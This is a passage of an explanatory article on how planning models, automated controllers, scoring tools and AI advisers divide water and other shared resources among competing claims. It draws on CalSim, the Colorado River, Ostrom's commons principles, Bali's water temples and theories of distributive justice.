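# How AI systems divide shared water, land and energy among competing claims

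## What an allocation system decides

An allocation system divides a resource among people and institutions that together want more of it than there is. Irrigation districts have allocated water for centuries through rotas, ditch masters and written rights. Software came later, and *CalSim* (Draper, Munévar and colleagues, 2004) dates the wide use of management models in water planning to the 1960s. Programs now also move canal gates, pick which customers lose power when a grid runs short, compare land-use plans and rank people who need a home.

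An allocator is any software that sets or recommends who gets how much. Claimants are the people, groups, institutions or ecosystems with a stake in the result. A wetland can't file for water, so somebody has to file on its behalf. A claim consists of an amount and a ground for it, such as law, prior use, need or contribution. Many problems arise because two claims of 30 units look identical in a spreadsheet even when one rests on an old water right and the other on thirst.

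### What kind of thing is being shared

Rivers, aquifers, open pastures and the water behind a dam are common-pool resources: it is hard to keep users out, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) distinguishes them from public goods, such as flood warnings, which are also open to everyone but which one person can use without leaving less for others.

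Rivalry and excludability both come in degrees. Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, argues that whether a provider can exclude people depends on current technology and institutions. This matters to anyone installing an allocator, because a canal gate that closes on a remote command makes exclusion easy where it used to take a guard and a padlock. On a congested power line, one customer's use leaves less for the others, but a utility can already disconnect a house far more easily than a river authority can stop a pump.

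Subsidised housing is a rationed stock, a limited number of homes with an owner and a waiting list. It is not a common-pool resource, because a housing agency can easily exclude people. Housing still belongs in the comparison because the competing claims raise the same problem and the scoring tools that agencies use are unusually well documented.

### Five kinds of allocator

A planning model simulates a resource over many years under proposed rules, so that people can compare outcomes before they choose. For example, modellers used the Colorado River Simulation System to test each proposed replacement for the rules expiring in 2026 against 400 sequences of river flow (Callihan, 2026, *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*).

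The model is only advisory, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), a federal environmental impact statement, illustrates how far its advice goes. Users of a public web tool entered more than 500 operating strategies. The upstream and downstream states submitted rival proposals, and the bureau concluded from preliminary modelling that neither gave a proper basis for running Lake Powell and Lake Mead together. The modelling narrowed the options, but consensus "did not materialize", according to the bureau's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), and the Department of the Interior issued a ten-year decision framework with operating guidelines for only 2027 and 2028. The Colorado River Water Availability Study (2009) had already found that rival water interests rarely endorse a model and all its data, though they will often accept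 it as the best tool available for a particular job.

Real-time controllers read sensors and move gates, pumps or switches, often with nobody approving each move. Béni Moussa, an irrigated area of 69,600 hectares in Morocco, still runs partly on equipment from the 1950s. Serdouni, in *Kanalen uit jaren 50 worden slim in Marokko*, reported in September 2026 that automatic gates and software will set how much water each part of the area receives. The regional agricultural office had only selected a bid by then, so there is no operating record to judge. China began modernising its ancient Qingtongxia irrigation area in March 2025. Qin (2026), in *Modern intelligent technology helps breathe new life*, describes a "digital brain" there, but the article comes from the state newspaper People's Daily and relies on the project's own managers.

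A scoring tool turns facts about people or places into numbers and ranks them by those numbers. In the 2010s, homelessness services across the United States adopted one called the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores how vulnerable a person is. Officially, the score is meant to inform a caseworker's decision, but where staff simply offer the next home to the person with the highest score, it determines who gets the home.

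A learned policy is a rule for acting that a program develops by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a reward that its designers specify. This training is called reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind trained one such policy on sensor records from its data centres, and it adjusts fans and chillers to save energy. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) calls it a notable real-world success. Two of the report's contributors work for DeepMind, which also helped fund it. The system serves one owner with one goal, which is much easier than dividing a river's water among competing users. Researchers have trained learned policies for water mostly in simulators.

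The last type of system is the language-model adviser, which answers questions in ordinary language. In *WaterCopilot*, Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for the Limpopo basin, which Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe share. It searches policy documents, queries live databases and raises alerts about matters such as the flow a river's ecosystem needs, but it doesn't allocate anything. The evidence for it is still thin. It scored 0.80 out of 1 overall on 30 test questions, using measures that a language model computed, and people haven't evaluated it at length. The version tested also couldn't extract tables or images from its documents, which often contain the numbers.

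### The example basin, and the vocabulary of optimisation

An invented river basin helps define the remaining terms. Its supply this year is 100 units of water. A town claims 30 units, upstream irrigators, who hold the oldest right, claim 60, downstream smallholders claim 40, and somebody claims 30 for a wetland. The claims total 160 units, so 60 will go unmet.

A program that divides the water needs an objective function, the quantity it makes as large or as small as possible. Maximizing total water delivered doesn't determine how to divide it, because every division that uses up the supply delivers exactly 100 units. The program returns whichever of these divisions its search happens to reach. The same problem can occur in CalSim, the planning model for California's two big water projects, one state and one federal. Central Valley Modeling's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that CalSim's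 current version can arrive at non-unique solutions when many local diversions carry the same weight.

A weight is a number in the objective function that sets how much one goal counts relative to the others. If each unit delivered to the town has a weight of 8, to the irrigators 7, to the smallholders 4 and to the wetland 2, the tie disappears. The program fills the claims in that order, giving 30 units to the town, 60 to the irrigators, the last 10 to the smallholders and none to the wetland. In a case this simple, only the order of the weights matters, so raising the town's weight from 8 to 800 would not change the allocation.

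In a real river the sizes of the weights matter as well, because some water gets used twice. Suppose half of what the irrigators take drains back into the river, where the smallholders can use it, and a dry year brings only 80 units. A unit sent to the town scores 8. A unit sent to the irrigators scores 7, plus 2 for the half unit that goes on to the smallholders, for a total of 9. The program now gives the irrigators their full 60 units and leaves the town 20, even though the town has the highest weight. Partly because of such return flows, *Unit Penalty Setting for Linear Programming Based Priority Simulation Models*, which offers an automated method for CalSim, calls the setting of weights "a matter of some art and controversy".

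A constraint is a condition that the solution must meet, however much it worsens the objective. In the earlier example with 100 units and no return flow, requiring at least 15 for the wetland still leaves the town with 30, but cuts the irrigators to 55 and the smallholders to zero. The weights determine who gives up water for the wetland, and most of it may well come from the poorest farmers in the basin. If the engineer turns all four claims into constraints, there is no solution. Modellers avoid this by using what Draper and colleagues describe as soft constraints, which are targets that the program may miss at a penalty. The penalty is part of the objective function, so it is another weight.

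A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Money is the most common proxy. *A Multiobjective Optimization Framework for Irrigation Water Allocation (2025)* compares several models, and the one that maximises net economic benefit favours farming and can leave the river with less of the water its ecosystem needs. In the example basin, a crop-income objective would give the wetland nothing because it earns no crop income, and would undercount any smallholder whose family eats the harvest.

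The problem formulation consists of the objectives, constraints, boundaries and data that people choose before the program starts to search. The output may amount to a sharing rule, which is a procedure that turns a supply and a set of claims into an amount for each claimant. Often nobody has stated the rule, so it has to be worked out from the weights.

### Why arithmetic can't settle the missing 60 units

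Any four amounts that add up to 100, with no claimant receiving more than its claim, fit the facts of the example basin equally well, and there are infinitely many such sets. Efficiency doesn't narrow the choice either, because every division below uses all 100 units, so no claimant can gain without another losing.

| Claimant | Claim | Weights of 8, 7, 4 and 2 | Smallest squared losses, in units | Smallest squared losses, as shares of each claim |
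|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 30 | 30 | 15 | 22.3 |
| Upstream irrigators | 60 | 60 | 45 | 29.1 |
| Downstream smallholders | 40 | 10 | 25 | 26.3 |
| Wetland | 30 | 0 | 15 | 22.3 |
| Total | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Squaring the losses makes one large loss count for more than several small ones, which most people would find reasonable. If losses are measured in units, everybody loses 15. But 15 units is half of the town's claim and only a quarter of the irrigators', so an engineer might prefer to measure each loss as a share of the claim before squaring it. That change increases the irrigators' loss by about 16 units. An agency could truthfully describe either version as minimising shortage.

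If the law puts the oldest right first, the irrigators take 60 units, but a legislature or a court made that judgement earlier and the program merely carries it out. That leaves 40 units to meet the other 100 units of claims, so someone still has to decide how to divide them among the town, the smallholders and the wetland. Lining the canals or building storage might shrink the shortfall from 60 to, say, 40. That is well worth doing, but somebody would still have to decide who bears the remaining shortfall.

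### Where one group's priority can get in

The judgement about how to divide a resource can enter an allocation system in six places: who is counted, what is measured, the starting entitlements, the weights, the constraints, and who may override the result.

Leaving a claimant out in effect ranks it last, and this can happen without ill will. In *Who Speaks for the Water?*, Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues (2026) simulated a dispute over a proposed reservoir in Chile's Longaví basin. They name Indigenous people among those whom Chilean water law has kept in a subordinate position, yet none of their seven types of simulated participant is an Indigenous community. That may just reflect who lives along the Longaví, but a reader would want to know whether it does. A system can also include a claimant but keep its terms fixed. In the Colorado study, the Bureau of Reclamation used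 the same assumptions about reduced deliveries to Mexico under every alternative, because a 1944 treaty governs those deliveries. An appendix varies the assumptions, but none of the alternatives offers Mexico different terms.

How claims are measured also affects the allocation, though less visibly. The version of CalSim that Draper and colleagues describe estimates farm demand from an assumed cropping pattern and a soil moisture budget, but typically sets city demand at the contracted amount. It therefore treats an estimate of need and a legal entitlement as the same kind of number. Draper and colleagues also concede that fish protection and recreation usually can't be expressed in the same units as everything else. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Securing freshwater for all* points out that many regions of sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and South America lack full monitoring networks for rainfall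 and runoff, and Galaz and colleagues add that the most disadvantaged people tend to be the least visible in newer digital data. When such bias leads a system to withhold resources from a group, researchers call the result allocative harm.

An allocator that takes existing rights as its baseline also carries forward the effects of the history that produced them. Chile's 1981 Water Code created a market-oriented regime that, according to Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues, favoured those with legal and economic capacity. In the Longaví basin, nearly 80% of farmers hold less than 12 hectares, while a single forestry company has 3,086 hectares and more than 1,700 litres of water a second. The 2004 version of CalSim held contracts constant across a 73-year simulation and used contract entitlements as upper limits on deliveries, so it could be used to estimate how reliably each contractor would get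 its water but not to judge whether the contracts were fair.

The people who build CalSim are open about where its weights come from. Draper and colleagues call them subjective factors that reflect the preferences of "users", meaning the people who run the model, not those who drink the water. Central Valley Modeling puts regulatory requirements among the highest weights, at around 5,000, and explains that the numbers come from expert opinion, engineering judgement and trial and error. Relying on judgement isn't improper, since somebody has to choose the weights, and people can at least dispute them when they are published.

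When a system uses constraints, the allocation depends on which goals become constraints and which go into the objective. The traditional method keeps one goal in the objective and turns the others into constraints at levels the modeller picks. The program guarantees the constrained goals only their minimums and maximises the goal in the objective within those limits. The order of solving matters too. CalSim solves each month in a series of cycles, and earlier cycles take precedence, so an early cycle can fix an amount before the program processes a later claim.

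Finally, someone can usually override the result. Central Valley Modeling lists California's emergency petitions to relax water rules among the things CalSim leaves out. It attributes a mismatch with real operations in 2018 to the repair of the Oroville spillway, during which the state kept the lake lower than normal. On the Colorado, the Interior Department reserves the power to cut releases from Glen Canyon Dam or impose deeper shortages downstream in an emergency. A planning model can be useful without including such powers, but a controller that moves gates can't, because a farmer at the dry end of the canal needs to know who can switch it to manual and whose request would persuade them to do so.

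## Finding out how the resource is already shared

People who depend on a river, forest or canal nearly always have a way of sharing it before any software is introduced. They may follow a written rota or ask the neighbour upstream, or whoever is nearest the source may take first. Anyone building a system to allocate the resource has to find out what the existing arrangement is, because the new system will displace it whether or not the designers knew about it. Planners have often skipped this step, and for a long time they had a respectable theory to justify skipping it.

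### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal earns its owner $1 but does $2 of damage, shared equally by all ten. The owner gains $0.80 overall, while the group as a whole loses $1. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin concluded that such a resource needs either private owners or a government to control it. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) reports that until the 1980s many scholars presumed users couldn't organise themselves, and often recommended one of those two remedies.

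The sum is correct, but it assumes that the herdsmen have no rules and no reason to care what the others think of them. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases of pastures, fisheries and canals whose users had made and enforced their own rules, some for centuries. *The Commons* (Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan, 2023), a review of the research since then, explains why this is possible. Neighbours deal with each other repeatedly and over many things besides grass, so anyone known for cheating has a lot to lose.

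People seem more likely to cooperate when they expect to go on sharing a resource for a long time. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* (Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues) describes an online game in which players chose how much of a resource to extract. Players were greedy in short games but tended to cooperate in longer ones if they were rewarded for shared goals. They had no farms at stake, so this is only suggestive. Still, Hardin's account fits a resource that anyone can enter and leave, while Ostrom's fits one whose users expect to meet again next season. A designer can visit the place to find out which account fits it.

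### The eight principles as requirements on software

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University first looked for specific rules that long-lived systems shared, but found none. The systems did share more general features, which she summarised in eight "design principles". Cox and colleagues tested these principles against later research. They coded 91 studies, drew 77 separate cases from the detailed ones, and recorded for each case whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven in all.

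The second column below translates each principle into a requirement for an allocator. The translation is debatable because Ostrom was describing villages. However, computer scientists such as Jeremy Pitt have written several of the principles as formal rules for software.

| Principle | What an allocator would need | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear who may use the resource | A list of users that they can inspect and correct | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
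| 1b. Clear where the resource ends | A boundary that takes in every source people draw on, including wells beside a canal | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | Different rules for different places and seasons | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | Records of labour and money put in, as well as water taken out | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | Weights, limits and schedules that users can change | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
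| 4a. Someone monitors the resource and its users | Measurements of both supply and withdrawals | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | Readings open to users, and an operator they can replace | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | A warning or small cut before a large one | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Someone nearby who can correct an allocation before the crop suffers | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
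| 7. Government accepts users' right to organise | No agency or vendor can overwrite local settings on its own | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems work in nested layers | Local groups divide their own share within limits for the whole basin | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

When software divides a resource, letting users change the rules means letting them change the numbers it uses. In the example basin, weights of 8, 7, 4 and 2 left the smallholders with 10 of the 40 units they claimed. A public meeting doesn't satisfy the third principle if the smallholders can speak but only a consultant can change the weights. The smallholders must be able to propose other weights, see what everybody would have received from last year's supply, and have the operator carry out whatever the users then agree on.

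Accountable monitoring has the most one-sided record in the table. Cox and colleagues illustrate it with two forests in the hills of Nepal. At Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid two guards and supervised them. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and by the end of the study overcutting was becoming a problem. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, although villagers had always collected leaf litter and fallen twigs, so the guards were enforcing a rule that few people accepted. If a water agency meters every farm but sends the readings only to its own office, its monitoring is more like Dhulikhel's. Agrawal and colleagues report from more recent studies that outsiders can introduce monitoring successfully, but only where users accept it.

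People sometimes monitor each other as a side effect of how they work. Farmers on one Peruvian irrigation system water one block of adjoining fields before moving on to the next, so they are all in the same place and can see how much water each of them takes. Automatic gates would end this monitoring, and the designers would have to replace it, for example with a display of gate readings that everyone can check.

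Several problems make these counts somewhat less reliable. Researchers chose which cases to write about, and many reports skipped some of the principles, so the rows rest on different subsets of between 22 and 63 cases. Cox and colleagues tested the principles one at a time, so their results don't show whether a given principle helps by itself or merely occurs alongside the others. The condition of a resource can also affect how people manage it. A statistical study of 95 forest systems in India found guards where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. Success here meant long-term care of the resource, so a village could count as a success even if some of its families got almost nothing.

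Even so, the evidence leans the same way for forests, fisheries and irrigation. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the 91 studies averaged 3.73. Most of the opposition came from nine theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33. Some of their criticisms are still useful to a designer. Herding groups in the Sahel, for instance, have overlapping zones and negotiate access as needed, so a map that gives each group one fixed polygon would be wrong.

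Agrawal and colleagues regard the principles as a first step. Ostrom later added scores of other factors, and the longer list has made studies harder to compare. The eight principles work better as questions for a first visit than as a pass-or-fail test of a system.

### Turns, labour and drought rules

Working rules often don't fit the fields in a database. On the irrigated plain around Valencia in Spain, one of Ostrom's main cases, farmers along a canal take water in a fixed order, and each may use as much as his crop needs if he wastes none. A table of cubic metres per farm couldn't record this rule, because it gives each farmer a turn rather than a set volume. In a severe drought, the canal's officers give priority to the crops in most danger. Irrigators elect the members of a water court, which hears disputes in public.

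Other rules change with the supply. Cox and colleagues report that irrigation communities in the Taos Valley of New Mexico divide water by the amount of land each member owns, which also determines how much maintenance work the member owes. When water is scarce, they depart from this rule so that every member has enough to survive. Peruvian villages have done much the same. A program that inferred the sharing rule from ten wet years of records would find the usual division but miss how it changes in a drought.

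In the 1990s Ostrom and the political scientist Wai Fung Lam studied more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by a government agency. The farmer-run canals were generally in better repair, delivered water more reliably to the far end and supported better harvests, even though the agency-run systems tended to have more modern dams. Nobody assigned canals to farmers or the agency at random, and the agency-run systems were often larger, so the differences can't be attributed entirely to management.

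Ostrom explains that a crude dam of stones and brush washes out and has to be rebuilt, so the farmers near it need labour from those downstream, who can ask for water in return. A concrete dam doesn't need that labour, so the downstream farmers lose their bargaining power. A remote-controlled gate could have the same effect, so this is worth knowing before automating anything.

### Bali's water temples

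Rice farmers in Bali belong to subaks, associations that share a single source of water. Low dams called weirs divert the island's rivers into canals. Each weir has a shrine, and larger temples stand above the fields. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes the Manuaba weir, which waters 350 hectares belonging to ten subaks. Representatives of the subaks meet once a year at a temple to choose a cropping pattern.

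Accounts differ over how much the priests decide. Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo write in their teaching case, *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, that priests set the irrigation schedules after consulting farmers. Lansing, Thurner and colleagues report in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (2017) that subaks choose the schedules by consensus at their meetings. They also report that measured water flows in a group of ten subaks followed the agreed schedule. A designer would have to find out locally who sets the schedule, because that determines who should be able to change it in a new system.

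The schedules balance pest control against water supply. If neighbouring fields lie fallow at the same time, rats, insects and plant diseases lose their food and habitat over a wide area. Lansing and Miller cite field data showing pest losses of about 1% with synchronised harvests and more than 50% with continual cropping. But rice needs the most water at the start of a planting cycle, so the rivers can't supply everybody if they all plant at once.

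Lansing and Miller reduce this to a game between two farmers. If both plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets a full harvest and the downstream farmer loses a fraction δ to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water but each loses a fraction ρ to pests that move between the fields. The upstream farmer therefore always prefers to plant together, and the downstream farmer does too if ρ is at least as large as δ. In that case they only need somebody to choose the date. A temple can do this without any power to punish, because neither farmer gains by planting on a different date.

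The problem is harder when water shortage hurts the downstream farmer more than pests do. Suppose the water loss δ is 40% of a harvest and the pest loss ρ is 30%. Planting together yields 1.6 harvests in total and planting apart yields 1.4, but the downstream farmer prefers to plant apart because he loses 30% instead of 40%. The upstream farmer can change that by letting more water pass. If he accepts a loss of 12% and the downstream farmer's loss falls to 28%, both do better than if they planted apart.

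A survey of 150 farmers in ten subaks fits this account. Asked whether pests or water shortages were worse, almost all the farmers in the middle and lower parts of a subak said water shortages, while those at the top were about evenly split. An engineer who measured only the flows might mistake the water that upstream farmers let pass for a surplus.

The Green Revolution, the international drive to raise harvests with new crop varieties and chemicals, reached Bali in the early 1970s. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, the government required farmers to plant fast-growing rice two or three times a year. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and the temples no longer controlled irrigation. Harvests rose dramatically at first, according to Wei and colleagues. Then district offices began to report "chaos in the water scheduling"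 and rapidly growing numbers of pests. A rice that resisted an insect called the brown planthopper succumbed to a virus, and the variety that resisted the virus succumbed to a fungus. Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly the whole crop. When farmers asked to go back to the temple schedules, officials attributed the request to religious conservatism.

Lansing and Miller treat the episode as a natural experiment, but the programme changed the rice, fertiliser, pesticides and schedules together, and pesticides can also kill the insects that eat pests. The collapse alone can't show how much of the damage came from losing the schedules.

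To separate these effects, in 1993 the anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a computer simulation of 172 subaks on two rivers. It calculated rainfall, river flow, irrigation demand, rice growth and pest numbers for each subak every month. Its predictions for two harvests in 1989 correlated with the real yields at about 0.90. Lansing and Kremer then held the environment constant and varied only the planting schedules. When each subak chose its schedule at random, pests spread and the predicted yield was 4.9 tons per hectare. When the whole watershed planted together, water ran short. Planting in the clusters that the temples had set gave the highest yields. According to a 1994 newspaper story, reprinted as IWMI's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, the temple schedules came out best with the new rice as well as the old, so farmers could apparently have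 had the new varieties without giving up the schedules.

In another experiment, each subak started with a random schedule and each year copied whichever of its four nearest neighbours had harvested more than it had. Average yields rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tons, the schedules stabilised within ten simulated years, and the resulting map looked much like the temples' real one. This shows that farmers could have arrived at such a pattern without a central planner, but not that they did. The result also depends on pests, since very little coordination appeared when Lansing and Miller set pest damage low. Two harvests in one year are a weak test of a model this size, but others can examine it because Janssen (2014) published a working replication of the neighbour-copying version, *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system*.

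The simulation persuaded officials where Lansing's earlier explanations hadn't, and by 1994 the bank had admitted its error. Lansing and Kremer had hoped the program would give the farmers more influence. But Wei and colleagues report that officials agreed to install it in their own irrigation offices, reasoning that it was too technical for farmers and that those offices ultimately controlled the dams. This could have taken scheduling away from the farmers, even though the model had vindicated their schedules. The newspaper story describes a later version meant for farmers as well as government advisers.

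### Whom a local arrangement leaves out

The planners in Bali were wrong to ignore the temples, but a designer can also err by copying a local arrangement unchanged. Some critics whom Cox and colleagues review don't object to users changing the rules, but worry that powerful locals or outside officials will take over the process while the meetings carry on as before. Researchers call this elite capture when locals do it. In one Tanzanian village, the residents' assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing land had little effect. An allocator that took its weights from such an assembly would present a few people's preferences as if the residents had agreed to them.

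Women often fare badly under existing arrangements. Agrawal and colleagues cite studies in which men control the resource, while women have less access to it and face harsher penalties. In other studies, men hold the formal rights to pasture and livestock, while women do much of the work of tending them. A list of claims built from the register of rights would leave these women out. People without land have a similar problem. The Taos rule divides water among members by the land they own, so a labourer with no field gets no irrigation share in a good year, and the survival rule for droughts protects only members.

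Finding these people requires not only interviewing the committee but also walking to the end of the canal in a dry month, talking to those who fetch water or work on other people's fields, and comparing who actually got water with who was due it under the rota. The research literature offers limited help because, as Agrawal and colleagues concede, commons researchers have studied how arrangements last more than how unfair ones change.

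Size is another limit, because reputation restrains people who know each other, and in a large basin most users never meet. The principle of nested layers also has the weakest statistical support of the eight. At Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishing communities and newcomers fought over access during the 1990s, and the violence culminated in 1999, when four people were shot. The national government stepped in to mediate, but there was little sign of success when Cox and colleagues wrote.

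Even a strong local institution can't control everything that affects it. Subaks can still adapt. In a 2023 trial that Lansing, Kremer and colleagues describe in *Adaptive irrigation management by Balinese farmers reduces greenhouse gas emissions*, farmers who varied their flooding got higher yields than from constantly flooded fields. Around the resort of Canggu, however, Mondy (2026) reports in *Where Has Bali's Fresh Water Gone?* that farmland has shrunk by 60% as tourist development spreads, and that subak practice is disappearing with it. Farmers can't use a cropping calendar to control a hotel's well. The hotel's owner doesn't need the farmers' labour or good opinion, so any agreement between them would have to rest on claims that strangers can check.

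## Recording the claims and their grounds

Strangers who share a river can check each other's claims only if someone has written them down. A claims register is a table that lists each party with a stake in the resource, how much whoever speaks for that party says it should get, and why. An allocator needs only the amounts to run, so a builder in a hurry may leave out the reasons, but the people affected care about those too. Gurney, Mangubhai and colleagues, in *Equity in environmental governance*, argue that conflict grows and cooperation declines when local people think a distribution is unfair.

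### A register for the example basin

| Field | Town | Upstream irrigators | Downstream smallholders | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Need, for the household part | Prior use | Need, and long custom | Survival of its birds and fish |
| Amount | 30 units, of which households use 12 | 60 units | 40 units, of which food plots use 16 | 30 units; below 15 it dries out |
| Timing and quality | Every day; clean enough to treat | April to September; low in salt | April to September; low in salt | One flood in March, then a trickle; cool |
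| Legal force | Supply contract | Oldest right, which a court has confirmed | None in writing | A wildlife law that names no amount |
| Evidence | Meter readings | Court decree, gate records | Interviews, crop survey | Bird counts, flow records |
| Who speaks for it | Elected council | Association's board | Two canal committees, and women growers separately | An officer of the environment agency |
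| May it be traded? | No | Yes, within limits | Only if the group agrees | No |

The town says it needs its 30 units of water, but only 12 go to households, and the rest goes to lawns, car washes and a bottling plant. An engineer who records "need" as the ground for all 30 units gives watering lawns the same standing as drinking water. When a ground supports only part of a claim, the engineer should split the claim in the register.

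Ground and legal force need separate columns because a strong reason can have weak legal backing. The smallholders have farmed there for generations but hold no permit. If the database requires a permit number, their claim can't be recorded, so the form has to accept "none" and "disputed" as answers. It should also distinguish a blank from a zero. Many programs treat a blank amount as zero, which would wrongly show no demand for a claimant whose needs nobody has measured yet.

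Timing can reduce a conflict. The wetland needs most of its water in March, before the irrigators open their gates, so the two compete only if a dam can store that water for later.

The trading field is the easiest to get wrong. If half of what the irrigators take drains back into the river, as in the dry-year example, selling all 60 units to a buyer outside the basin would also take away 30 units the smallholders now use. The irrigators can safely sell only the 30 units their crops use up.

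### Helping the worst off, the best off or whoever gains most

A register lists the reasons but doesn't rank them. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) draws on the political theorist Jon Elster, whose 1992 book *Local Justice* examined how institutions such as draft boards and transplant committees choose among people. Elster calls this justice "local" because each institution settles on principles for its own good or burden, and a principle that suits kidneys may not suit school places. Some institutions hold lotteries or run queues, others go by status, age or sex, and some yield to influence.

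Das concentrates on principles based on people's welfare, because data and prediction can help most with those. These principles become precise once a single number represents each person's welfare. An institution can then help the person who has the lowest welfare now, the person who would have the highest welfare after receiving the resource, or the person whose welfare would rise the most.

Suppose a river authority has one spare turn of water and three farmers want it. Welfare here means the percentage of a family's yearly food that its harvest covers.

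| Farmer | Without the water | With the water | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, on salty soil | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Bruno, on good soil that is short of water | 45 | 80 | 35 |
| Carla, who has a well | 85 | 95 | 10 |

Given the same data, Ana gets the water if it goes to the worst off, Carla if it goes to whoever ends up best off, and Bruno if it goes to whoever gains most.

Institutions use each of these principles. Most homelessness services in the United States try to house the most vulnerable first, and transplant systems often favour the sickest patient. Some selective public schools admit children who are already gifted and will leave with the best results, whether or not the school helps them much. Battlefield doctors treat the people whom treatment will help most, passing over those who would recover anyway and those who cannot be saved.

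Das doesn't think any of these is best everywhere. Transplanting healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall, but people would then live with the thought that doctors might abandon them when they became very ill. A river authority would be doing something equivalent if it told Ana that her soil was too poor to be worth watering. That may be sound agronomy, but she would need another source of food.

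The principles also differ in how much guesswork they require. To find the worst off, the authority only has to know each claimant's current situation. To choose Bruno, it has to predict what he would harvest with water he hasn't had. If his ditch leaks and he reaches only 54, his gain falls to 9, and either neighbour would have gained more from the water. Das warns that such predictions are weakest for groups that have rarely received the resource, because few records show what happened when they did. But a rule that favours need gives people a reason to look needier than they are. Das reports that this has happened in homelessness services in Los Angeles, and points to research on using later audits to deter applicants from exaggerating.

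Decisions that are each fair on their own can together disadvantage one group. Smallholders, for example, might come last for water because they hold no water right, last for electricity because their line is costly to maintain, and last for building permits because they live on a flood plain. A register that covers only water would not show this.

### Rescher's canons, and claimants who vote on them

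Welfare leaves out several grounds in the example basin's register, such as prior use and the labour that somebody put into the canal, neither of which shows how well off the irrigators are. In *Distributive Justice* (1966), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher described seven "canons", each of which would treat people according to one ground: equality, need, ability or achievement, effort, productivity, usefulness to the public, or supply and demand. He thought that each fails as a complete theory because it ignores the other grounds. On his account, justice means treating people according to their legitimate claims, so a group has to decide which claims are legitimate in its own case and what to do when they conflict.

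Computer scientists became interested because networks of devices with different owners also have to share things. Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, point out that agreeing on rules for sharing does not settle whether the result is fair. In *Distributive Justice for Self-Organised Common-Pool Resource Management*, Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth (2014) responded with a working version of Rescher's theory, in which each canon is a function that ranks the claimants using the group's records. The function for productivity, for example, ranks highest whoever has contributed most to the pool, while the one for equality ranks highest whoever has received least so far.

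The program turns each ranking into points using a Borda count. With three claimants, the top one gets 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1. To score a claimant, the program multiplies the claimant's points under each canon by that canon's weight and adds the results. It then serves claimants in order of score.

The claimants set the weights themselves. In *Distributive Justice*, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) give an example with three claimants and three canons.

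| Claimant | Points from need | Points from productivity | Points from effort | Score if all weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Each claimant ranks the canons by the number of points it received from each. These rankings also become points, which tied canons split equally. A gives need 3 points and the other canons 1.5 each. B gives productivity 3, effort 2 and need 1. C gives effort 3 and the others 1.5 each. The totals are 5.5 for need, 6 for productivity and 6.5 for effort. The average is 6, so the program lowers the weight of need, raises the weight of effort and leaves the weight of productivity unchanged. Pitt and Mertzani connect this to Ostrom's third principle, that people affected by rules should help to change them.

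The example also shows a weakness, because C was already ahead and the vote strengthens the canon that favours C. If the weights move to 0.9, 1 and 1.1, A's score falls from 5 to 4.8 and C's rises from 7 to 7.1. A, the neediest of the three, falls further behind because the other two do better under other canons. A canon of equality would counter this over time, since C would drop in its ranking after receiving more. But the claimants also vote on that canon's weight, so a group that wants to protect a minority would have to set a minimum weight for it before the voting starts.

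Ranking also discards how much claims differ in size. A claimant who needs ten times as much as the next one gets a single extra point, the same as a claimant who needs slightly more. Someone also has to decide who counts as one voter. The town's thousands of residents and the irrigators' association might each have one vote, and the wetland is represented only if its officer votes. The experiments that Pitt and Mertzani describe used software agents, some of them programmed to cheat, so they can test whether the method works despite rule-breaking but not whether farmers would accept its results.

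### Power, salmon and mist at Snoqualmie Falls

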